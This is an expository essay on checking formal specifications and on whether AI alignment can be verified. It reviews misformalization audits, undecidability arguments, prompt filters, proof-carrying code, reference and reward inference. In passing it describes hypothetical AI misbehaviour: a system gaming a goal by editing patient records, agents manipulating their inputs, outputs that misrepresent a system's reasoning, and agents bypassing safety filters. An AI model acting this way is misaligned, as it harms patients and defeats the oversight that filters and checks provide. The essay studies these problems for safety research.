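Searching for counterexamples is one of the easiest ways to check a specification. If a sentence of the form "every number passes this check" is false, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a counterexample. For (n − 1) + 1 = n, the first number it tries, 0, is one. A program can also search for a contradiction among the hypotheses, which would expose the CombiBench error.

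The maintainers of the Google DeepMind collection regularly run AlphaProof, the company's theorem-proving system, on the statements and their negations. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. Warning signs include a surprisingly easy proof of a famous open problem and a disproof of a special case that mathematicians know to be true.

Searching for counterexamples can't catch a statement that is true but isn't what its author meant, because a true statement has no counterexamples. If someone leaves half of the goal out of a theorem, the remaining statement can still be true and provable. Proving it won't expose the omission unless somebody notices that the proof was too easy.

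Some tools look for risky patterns instead. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tools issue a warning if a formula subtracts one natural number from another and they cannot prove that the second is no larger than the first. This catches many encoding errors, but it can also produce false warnings when the condition that makes the subtraction safe is in a form the tools can't use. On ProverBench, a second check by a language model reduced 427 warnings to 277 without losing any confirmed defects.

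### Test cases and second opinions

Tests can catch errors that counterexample search misses, because they add information about what the author intended. In one CLEVER exercise, the task is to find the median of a list, but for lists of even length the reference specification uses the average of the smallest and largest members. A test on 1, 2, 3, 10 reveals the mistake, because the median is 2.5 and the specified value is 5.5, but a test on 1, 2, 3, 4 misses it because both values are 2.5. Testing therefore catches the error only if the tester thinks of a list for which the two values differ.

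More than a third of the statements in the Google DeepMind collection are tests and basic facts about definitions, most of them with proofs. A contributor who had tried to prove that the polynomial x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have found the faulty definition at once. But automatically generated tests seem to miss many errors. Sosso and colleagues cite earlier work in which such tests flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications.

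Another approach is to have someone else write the specification independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, this revealed more faults than attempts to prove programs correct did. Two independent authors are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, but three of the agents' specifications were equivalent to a faulty reference specification because they contained the same error.

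The test of equivalence can itself be faulty. In CLEVER, two specifications count as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, whatever they are about, and the Claude agent proved two equivalences between such specifications. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example of a program that satisfies each specification, or comparing the specifications separately for each input and output.

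### Reviewers

Human reviewers can ask whether a statement has the intended meaning, which no purely formal check can do, but they miss errors. People wrote all of CLEVER's references, and half of them were arguably wrong. Even after the manual corrections to miniF2F, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found eight certified defects in each of the two new versions, three of them counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues had reported supplying a formal proof for every corrected statement. Since a proved statement cannot have a counterexample, the two groups may have examined different releases.

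Language models can review translations faster than people, but their reliability varies with the task. Ospanov and colleagues tested an automated judge on translations from English into Lean by the model Herald. The judge approved 97 per cent of the translations, while human experts approved 66 per cent. Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, so the judge had many chances to approve a wrong translation. When Herald had only one attempt, the judge approved fewer translations than the experts did on the original miniF2F.

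Ammanamanchi and colleagues described one type of error at a time to language models and asked whether it was present. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its reports were correct. The model can direct people to suspicious statements, but someone still has to decide which reports are right. The models were better at detecting missing conditions than at detecting that a Lean expression had the wrong meaning.

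### Proving that only one thing fits

Another way to check a definition is to prove that it has only one model, as Dedekind did for second-order arithmetic. Cousot shows that defining the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members has the same effect as requiring induction.

This kind of proof is good at revealing omissions. If the successor axioms left out induction, the attempt to prove uniqueness would fail and lead to the models with extra rows. The corresponding check for a program is to prove that exactly one output satisfies the specification for each input. That would expose specifications that no program can satisfy and many that are too weak. The specification for swapping cases, for example, would fail because it accepts any letter of the right case. But some good specifications would fail too. A polynomial can have several roots,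 and a specification for finding one may correctly accept any of them.

Even when only one function satisfies a specification, it may also not be the one the author meant. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers follows from two rules: n − 0 is n, and n − (m + 1) is the predecessor of n − m, where the predecessor of 0 is 0. Exactly one function satisfies these rules, and it makes (0 − 1) + 1 equal 1 rather than 0. Similarly, a specification for a cipher can determine every letter of the output and still shift the letters in the wrong direction. A program could then come with proofs that it is correct and that no other output is allowed, and still decrypt the messages its users wanted to encrypt.

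## Do these theorems limit what can be proved about an AI system?

Even when a specification expresses exactly what its author meant, someone still has to show that the system meets it. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that for every set of axioms, there are safe programs that cannot be proved safe from those axioms. They do not imply that any particular AI system is one of these programs, although several recent papers argue from them that nobody can show that an advanced AI system meets its specification.

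### A controller that PA cannot certify

Consider a controller for a valve that must stay closed. At step n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA. If so, it opens the valve. Otherwise it keeps the valve closed and goes on to step n + 1.

If PA is consistent, no number codes such a proof, so the valve never opens. PA can prove that the valve stays closed at any particular step, because the proof only has to work through the check for that step. But PA can't prove that it stays closed at every step, because that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), the valve opens at a nonstandard step, which no real clock will reach.

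A stronger theory can certify the controller. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, which implies that the valve stays closed. An engineer who relies on PA to certify other programs also has good reason to think this one is safe. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that every program is safe, so its certificates would be no evidence of safety.

The engineer could also use a simpler controller that keeps the valve closed without checking anything. If PA is consistent, both controllers keep the valve closed at every step, but PA can certify only the simpler one. Whether PA can certify a program therefore depends on its code as well as its behaviour, and the engineer can choose the code.

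### Rice's theorem

In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question about what a program does has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's code, such as how many states a Turing machine has, which an algorithm can easily count.

The valve example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given controller ever opens the valve. For any program p, we could build a controller that runs p with the valve closed and opens the valve if p halts. We could then use the algorithm to determine whether p halts, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for an AI system that runs a program and switches goals if the program halts.

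*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct argument. Given any algorithm that supposedly detects misaligned systems, the paper constructs a system that runs the algorithm on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned".

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but for each program there is still some method that gives the right answer. A given controller either opens the valve at some step or never does, so one of two trivial programs, one that prints "safe" and one that prints "unsafe", is correct for it. To find out which, we have to study that controller, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that we will fail.

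The same distinction applies to proofs. Suppose a consistent theory contains Robinson arithmetic, has axioms that a program can list, and proves the safety of every safe controller. We could then run any controller while searching for a proof that it is safe. Either the valve would open or the search would succeed, so we could decide the safety of every controller, which is impossible. Each such theory therefore fails to certify some safe controller, though another theory may do so. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this kind of limit well, as long as we don't read it to mean that there is a safe program no rulebook can certify.

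*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But some features of a system that can run any program may still be easy to predict. For example, a system with no connection to a valve will never open it, whatever program it runs. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes the narrower claim that an AI agent can't determine how far ahead its own predictions are reliable in arbitrary chaotic environments. This leaves open whether the agent can do so in the particular environment where it works.

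### A choice between two logics

The most extensive of these arguments is by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An AGI would be an AI system with general rather than specialized abilities, and he assumes that it could run any program. For a system that does not change, his argument has six premises:

1. Any framework for reasoning about such a system must contain PA.
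2. If the framework is first-order, its axioms have unintended models.
3. If it is second-order, it has no complete proof system.
4. A consistent framework that contains PA, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some sentences undecided.
5. Rice's theorem rules out a general verifier for unlimited inputs, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules one out for all finite machines.
6. Even for a fixed finite machine, verification can take too long.

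He concludes that no algorithm for certifying such systems can avoid all errors, approve every safe system and also finish in a practical amount of time.

To support the second premise, Gumbau Mezquita writes that first-order logic "does not contain PA". If this means that a first-order framework cannot include PA, it is wrong, because PA is a first-order theory. The rules of first-order logic alone don't prove PA's axioms, but nobody would try to verify a program without adding axioms.

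The mistake does not affect the fourth premise, because Gödel's theorem applies to PA and to any consistent, listable extension of it. But it undermines the supposed dilemma. A first-order framework can contain PA, and its unintended models don't make its proofs unreliable, because whatever follows from the axioms is true in all their models, including the intended one if the axioms are true there. A second-order framework can also have reliable proof rules, although they miss some truths. With either logic, the engineer gets certificates she can trust, but not for every safe system.

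Gumbau Mezquita infers that a verifier must either miss some genuine guarantees or be inconsistent. The first failure is less serious, because a verifier that sometimes reaches no verdict is still useful if it never approves an unsafe system. To show that nobody can certify a particular AGI, he would need to show that the axioms leave its safety undecided, and the general theorems don't show this.

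### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Real computers have finite memories, but considering only finite machines does not avoid all limits of this kind. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, provided the language has a symbol for a relation between two objects. By contrast, a program can list the sentences that are true in every structure, finite or infinite, by searching through proofs. A program can also list the sentences that fail in some finite structure, by trying one finite structure after another.

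The proof uses Turing machines again. For each machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run, from start to halt, as a grid of moments and tape cells. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. (In an infinite structure, a machine that never halts might "halt" at a nonstandard moment.) If a program could list all the sentences true in every finite structure, the list would include the negation of this sentence for every machine that runs forever. We could then find out whether a given machine halts by running it while watching the list for the negation of its sentence.

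Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as all possible hardware configurations. He concludes that we can check an AI system on one fixed finite machine, but can't certify that it is safe on all of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows only that no method can decide, for every sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. Many individual sentences have easy proofs that cover all finite machines at once. For example, a program that only keeps a valve closed will keep it closed however much memory the computer has. Engineers also rarely need a guarantee for machines of every size, and any fixed size limit leaves only finitely many cases to check.

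Gumbau Mezquita's sixth premise is about how long verification takes. The problem of checking a fixed finite machine is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. If some of these problems have no polynomial-time solution, as most computer scientists believe, then neither does this one. He claims that on this assumption, some specifications would have no verification method faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because the fastest method could take time that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

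Similar results exist for neural networks. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that deciding whether a network has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. NP-hardness implies that no method is fast in every case, unless P = NP. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several such results to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but notes that they concern the worst case. They don't imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify.

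### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers programs that modify themselves, representing modification as a rule that turns each program into a new one. He shows that, for a large class of these rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. He correctly applies Rice's theorem to this property.

He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. One of his own examples contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The hard cases in his theorem can be programs whose current safety is unknown.

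The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers 0 on input 0, and the modification makes it answer each input n as it used to answer n + 1. The modified program is then safe exactly when the original answers 0 on input 1. No algorithm can determine this for every program, even if we know that the original was safe.

A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour keeps changing. For example, a controller might rewrite the messages on its display every day without ever changing the code for the valve, and a simple induction proves that the valve stays closed. Gumbau Mezquita infers instead that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid his theorem, but the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses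 depends on which modifications are excluded, and his theorem can't be used to estimate the amount.

He makes a similar argument about verifiers that test a system on only finitely many inputs. For any such verifier that approves whatever passes its tests, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But he claims that every verifier that halts is limited in this way, which overlooks proofs about the code. For example, PA proves 0 + x = x for every x in a few lines, without checking each number.

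This also weakens his argument against using AI systems to supervise one another. He reasons that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, and so is just as hard to verify. But a supervisor can require a proof and block anything that lacks one, without having to predict everything the other system might do.

### Gödel's theorem and forbidden prompts

Developers of language models try to block certain prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues from Gödel's theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. His proof follows a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

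The proof assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since one can always make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, the following statement is therefore true:

Every program that prints x is longer than n.

A program can search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then print x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program stays the same, so if n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits. If it printed a prompt x, the statement about x would be false, but the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. So the checker accepts no proof of the statement for any x.

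This argument shows that the checker misses some truths about how long a program must be to print a prompt. Vassilev concludes that harmful prompts will evade the policy, but the proof doesn't concern whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose the policy forbids exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many of these, so the theorem applies, yet a simple program recognizes every one. The policy would still miss many dangerous requests, because it specifies "dangerous" poorly and not because of Gödel's theorem.

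Vassilev gives a second proof for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The proof allows that programs of length n or less may be able to print all the forbidden prompts, which would make the statement above false for every x. Vassilev treats the lack of a proof of this false statement as enough, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

He advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies. In an account from NIST (2026), the US standards institute where he works, he says the goal is to make new attacks too expensive to find. This advice is sensible, and the successful attacks on language models that he cites support it better than his theorems do.

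*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) claims still more broadly that every coherent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" misses some theorem, and applies this to AI systems, security mechanisms and even legal systems. However, a theorem that one system misses may be provable in another, and missing a theorem is not in itself a security flaw. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a research note, adds that a language model is not a first-order theory and has no well-defined consistency. On this view, Gödel's theorem applies to a learned system only when the system works as a theorem prover.

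*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to Lucas's argument about minds and machines. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. A system that is both can't match people at every task, because people can easily prove some answers that it can't. For example, a program could ask the system whether the program itself will halt, then halt if the system answers no and run forever if it answers yes or declines. A safe system has to decline, so anyone who assumes that it is safe can conclude that the program runs forever. The system could prove "if I am safe, the program runs forever". People get further because they assume that the system is safe, and Putnam made the same point about consistency in his reply to Lucas.

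### Designs that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but point out that it applies to arbitrary programs. Engineers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways they have proved preserve safety, instead of taking an arbitrary program and trying to discover whether it is safe. This produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof of safety.

They also propose that AI systems should always halt. A feedforward network does so because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, we can in principle check all 2^L inputs, though this soon becomes impractical as L grows. It takes less computation to check each output while the system runs and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless one. Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never happen,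 so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. If an agent calls the model repeatedly, that outer loop needs a limit too.

Halting alone is not enough to make safety decidable. Suppose the valve controller takes a number n, answers "open" if n codes a contradiction from PA and "closed" otherwise, and then stops. It halts on every input, but PA still can't prove that it always answers "closed". Melo and colleagues suggest that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but this also requires a limit on the inputs, as in their network example. They acknowledge that the resulting check may be intractable and that a system can halt without being aligned.

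They also propose giving the system a goal that penalizes it more and more heavily for continuing to run. They call this a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it guarantees only that stopping eventually scores better than continuing, and a system that pursues its goal badly might continue anyway. A step counter that cuts off the program doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do.

Gumbau Mezquita answers that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only replaces one difficulty with another. We can check one fixed machine, though this may take too long, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for certifying safety across all finite machines. This is a good objection to building a universal verifier for finite machines. It has little force against building systems from proven components, because the proof then comes from the construction and doesn't require a universal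 verifier.

### Proofs supplied with the program

In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. The user then runs a small program that checks the proof. The check always finishes because the proof is finite. The supplier has the harder task of finding the proof.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI system under this rule could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. A user who accepts only proofs from PA would indeed have to reject the valve controller, although it is safe if PA is consistent. But rejecting a safe program makes a system less useful without making it more dangerous.

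The same rule can apply to self-modification if each new version has to supply a proof before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system has to wait for the check, because otherwise it will act for a while without a certificate. He also objects that there is no general guarantee that the repeated checks are correct. But if the checker works correctly and its axioms are true, it never accepts an unsafe version, no matter how many versions there are. The difficulties with Löb's theorem return only if the system is also allowed to replace the checker, because it then needs a reason to trust the new one.

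Engineers can also ask for less than a permanent guarantee. They can ask whether the valve stays closed for the first trillion steps, which has the same answer in every model of PA and can be settled by calculation. Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting how many steps ahead an agent plans makes it blind to long-term consequences. Limiting the period a certificate covers doesn't have this effect. An agent could plan decades ahead with a one-day certificate that is renewed every morning. The weakness of short certificates is that an action today can cause harm after the certificate expires.

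### What about ordinary systems?

PA can't prove the valve controller safe because its author made the valve depend on whether PA is consistent. Ordinary controllers don't depend on this. When engineers can't prove that one is safe, the likelier reasons are that the program is too large to analyse, that they lack a good model of its surroundings, or that it has a fault.

An advanced AI agent might acquire a dependence of this kind without anyone intending it. Suppose the agent would abandon its instructions if it ever found a contradiction in ZFC. A safety proof that follows the agent's reasoning might then need to assume that ZFC is consistent. But if a separate filter blocks every command to open the valve, and the agent can't alter or bypass the filter, the proof doesn't have to consider the agent's reasoning.

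This works for a valve because a program can recognize the command to open it. For a requirement such as "do not harm people", the filter would need a test that distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones. Melo and colleagues consider defining that test the main practical difficulty with their proposal.

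## Can a specification fix what an AI system's goals refer to?

A filter can recognize the command that opens a valve because the command is a string of symbols inside the system. Patients and diamonds are outside the system, and a goal about them has to refer to those actual things, not just something with the same structure. Dedekind's axioms, by contrast, pin down the numbers only up to isomorphism, which is enough for arithmetic because, as Benacerraf observed, any isomorphic copy works equally well.

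Suppose a hospital instructs an AI system to make every patient well. Three patients share a ward, and one of them is ill. This structure is finite, so a single first-order sentence can specify it up to isomorphism. But the hospital's database may contain three records with the same structure, one of them marked ill, and the sentence is equally true of the records. A system that took the instruction to be about the records could carry it out by deleting the mark, which would leave the patient ill. Replacing the numbers with an isomorphic copy makes no difference to a mathematician, but replacing the patients with their records matters here.

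### Swapping patients and diamonds

It might seem that we could exclude the copy by saying more, for example that patients are people and records are not. Putnam's permutation argument shows that further sentences cannot do this by themselves. Take a world with four objects, the patients Ann and Ben and the diamonds D and E. Ann is ill, Ben wears D, and nothing else is ill or worn. Now swap Ann with D and Ben with E, and change what every word refers to accordingly:

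| Word | Usual reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | D |
| "Ben" | Ben | E |
| "D" | D | Ann |
| "E" | E | Ben |
| "patient" | Ann and Ben | D and E |
| "diamond" | D and E | Ann and Ben |
| "ill" | Ann | D |
| "wears" | Ben to D | E to Ann |

"Ann is ill" is still true, because "Ann" now names D and "ill" is true of D. "Some patient wears a diamond" is true because "wears" now relates E, which counts as a "patient", to Ann, who counts as a "diamond". "Every patient is ill" was false because Ben was a patient who wasn't ill, and it is still false because E now counts as a "patient" but not as "ill".

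Every other sentence in these words also keeps its truth value. The swap reassigns the names, properties and relations in the same way, so the simplest sentences are unaffected. The truth of sentences built with "not" and "and" depends only on the truth values of their parts, and "every" and "some" still range over the same four objects. If we add "patients are people", the swap also changes what "people" refers to, so that sentence keeps its truth value too.

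This proof doesn't show that an AI system might neglect Ann. Suppose the goal is to make "no patient is ill" true, and we make the same swap in every possible situation. The new "ill" is then true of D exactly when Ann is ill. The sentence is true in the same situations on both interpretations, so a system that makes it true on the new one has to cure Ann.

The dangerous reinterpretations are those that match ours in every situation so far but differ later. If all the hospital's records are accurate, "ill" could mean "has a record with the mark" without making any sentence about the ward false. The two meanings apply to different patients only when somebody changes a record without changing the patient's health. This problem doesn't depend on any theorem about isomorphic structures, because being ill and having a marked record are different conditions that have so far occurred together.

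### Natural referents and causes

Button and Walsh cite the philosopher David Lewis (1984) among those who answer Putnam by saying that some isomorphic models are better candidates for reference than others. Lewis held that some classes are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. Diamonds resemble one another because they are all crystals of carbon, whereas the new "ill" is true of a diamond because of what is happening to Ann. The reply to Putnam's "just more theory" objection is the same as it was for causes. If naturalness does fix reference, it does so whether or not anyone has a theory of it.

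Naturalness helps more with some goals than with others. It favours "diamond" over "diamond until 2030 and glass afterwards". It helps less with "patient", because whether someone on a waiting list is a patient depends on the hospital's rules. It also doesn't clearly favour patients over their records, because the records are a fairly uniform class too.

Causal links have a similar weakness. They explain why a nurse's word "patient" refers to patients and not to diamonds. But the causal chain from a patient to an AI system may pass through a nurse, a form and a database, and the system's input depends on every link. Something else has to make the system's goal concern the patient and not a later link, such as the database record. We can at least test which one the goal concerns by giving the system a false record of a patient who is plainly ill and seeing what it does.

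### When the world model changes

The problem becomes harder if the system revises its picture of the world. De Blanc (2011) gave an early statement of this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all. It needs a translation of its old goal into the new model before it can plan.

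One could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the inputs are only a proxy for what the programmers care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

His own proposal is to match the states of the two models. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searches for translations in both directions, which may be probabilistic, so that each model predicts the effects of actions and the resulting observations as well as possible through the other. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ones and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old middle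 places. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place 0, as intended.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. It also has a limitation that his example doesn't reveal. He requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on their labels. Suppose the agent could only walk forward or turn around, and could see only whether there was a wall in front of it. Turning the whole corridor through 180 degrees would then leave the structure unchanged. A translation that exchanged the two ends would score exactly as well as one that didn't, and the agent might go to the wrong end. In the original example, the agent's view of the right end prevents this. The translation succeeds because the sensors connect both models to the same corridor.

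*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a result by John Wentworth and David Lorell on "natural latents" that gives conditions under which such a translation must exist. If two models make the same predictions using different hidden variables, and the conditions hold, the hidden variables of one can be translated into those of the other. The result is related to Lewis's idea because it singles out concepts that any good model of the same data would need. But it only covers models whose predictions agree, and an agent often replaces a model because the new one predicts better, as quantum physics does.

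### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An AI system could infer its goal from what people do instead of being given a written one. Inverse reinforcement learning methods do this by looking for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, that would explain the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward function.

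People don't always act in their own interests, so explaining their behaviour requires both a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with every reward, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

Such a planner looks like a cheat, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. But consider a man who takes his medicine every day. These explanations are all simple:

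- He wants nothing, and does what he does regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always does what he wants most.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does at each moment, and always does what he wants least.

Each is barely longer than a description of his behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. Worse, we can't use simplicity to decide whether to help him get well or fall ill. Suppose the correct explanation is that he wants to be healthy and plans fairly well, with some lapses. We can reverse the sign of every reward and add an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs again before planning. Under this new explanation, he wants to be ill but is very bad at achieving it. It predicts the same behaviour as the correct explanation and is barely longer.

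Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program and assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Under that assumption, the argument about reversed rewards is a proof. Their further claim, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

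Like the permutation argument, the proof changes two things at once so that their combined effect stays the same. The difference is that a machine acting on the reversed reward would do harm. Observing the man in more situations wouldn't help, because the reversed explanation fits his behaviour there too. People do manage to judge what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observation. One such assumption might be that people usually get what they want in simple, familiar choices.

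### What later results add

Most work on identifiability, the question of how far data determine a reward, supplies the missing assumption by fixing the planner. It typically supposes that people choose better actions with higher probability, according to a known formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains what is still left open. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add to the reward for each action

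Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ at the next state),

where β is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an endless sequence of states, what the agent loses at one step it gets back at the next, so its total changes only by Φ of the starting state. No action affects that, so behaviour stays the same. Ignoring the discount, this is like charging someone to enter a room and refunding the money when they leave. However much behaviour we record in one environment, the reward is determined only up to such changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general collections of states and actions, with a further exception for actions that the observed agent has no chance of taking.

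This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. If actions start to have different effects, the added terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can make different actions optimal. The remedy is to observe people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that what we learn from several environments is guaranteed to transfer to new ones if their transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the data don't fully determine the reward. A transition matrix gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the matrices are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that when agents care about one another's rewards, the ambiguity remains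 unless we observe them in several groups. Since a player's exact reward can be impossible to recover, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead seeks one that leads to approximately the same strategic responses.

Uncertainty about beliefs causes as much trouble as uncertainty about goals. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out, a man who reaches for a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the problem also arises when we try to predict an AI system whose goal we know. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the true effects of each on patients' blood pressure and health. A doctor now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes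 their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models are consistent with everything anyone has observed:

| Internal model | Success rate of treatment 0 with the drug | Success rate of treatment 1 with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4/5 | 2/5 |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a choice in the new setting. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

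An agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the environment if its goal is known and the tests are varied enough. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that have a known goal and choose nearly optimally under a wide range of interventions. A tester might set a hidden condition with probability α and raise α until the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent expects both treatments to do equally well, which gives an equation for its estimates of their effects. Enough such equations determine an approximate causal model of the environment. Levine notes that behaviour can't determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

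### Words learned from use

A language model learns a word such as "patient" from text rather than from axioms. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such a model learns by predicting the next word, such as "mat" after "the cat sat on the". It represents words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. Theorems about the models of a set of axioms therefore don't apply directly to what it has learned. But a text contains only words in relation to other words, so one can still ask what connects the word "patient" to patients. Schüle holds that a model trained only on text lacks reference.

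Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they would naturally understand her as saying something true. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention affects what her words mean. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, language models have no such intentions because their training only teaches them which pieces of text follow which.

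One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning is relevant. This is true of the encoding the model receives as input, but Schüle explains that later processing takes the context into account, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". This answers that reason but doesn't show that the model intends anything.

The main opposing view is that speakers get a word's reference from the community they learned it from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. That is her only belief about him, and it is false. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their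 words in the same way. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Steffen Koch defended a similar view in 2025 for proper names and certain other terms.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, so whoever borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention can be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that a language model can't have it. Both sides accept that many interpretations fit the same text. They disagree about what borrowing a word requires, and no theorem bears on that question.

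What an AI system's words refer to may matter less for safety than it seems to, because it is a separate question from what the system's actions promote. Even if the word "patient" in its output refers to patients, the system might still choose its actions by their effect on patients' records. It might also reliably get patients treated even if its outputs are strictly meaningless.

### The specification trap

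Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of human values is enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. He applies this to reward functions, to preferences learned from human rankings, and to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own outputs to fit written principles. His argument combines three difficulties:

- Facts about what people choose do not imply what anyone ought to choose, as David Hume observed.
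- Human values such as liberty and equality conflict, and Isaiah Berlin held that no common scale exists on which to weigh them.
- Advanced AI changes the world, and with it the meaning of the words in the specification. A developer might require "transparency", meaning clear explanations, before systems could produce clear explanations that misrepresent how they reached their answers.

Spizzirri thinks the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, more data about choices might not help with the first difficulty, because if values conflict, the data will contain the conflict too.

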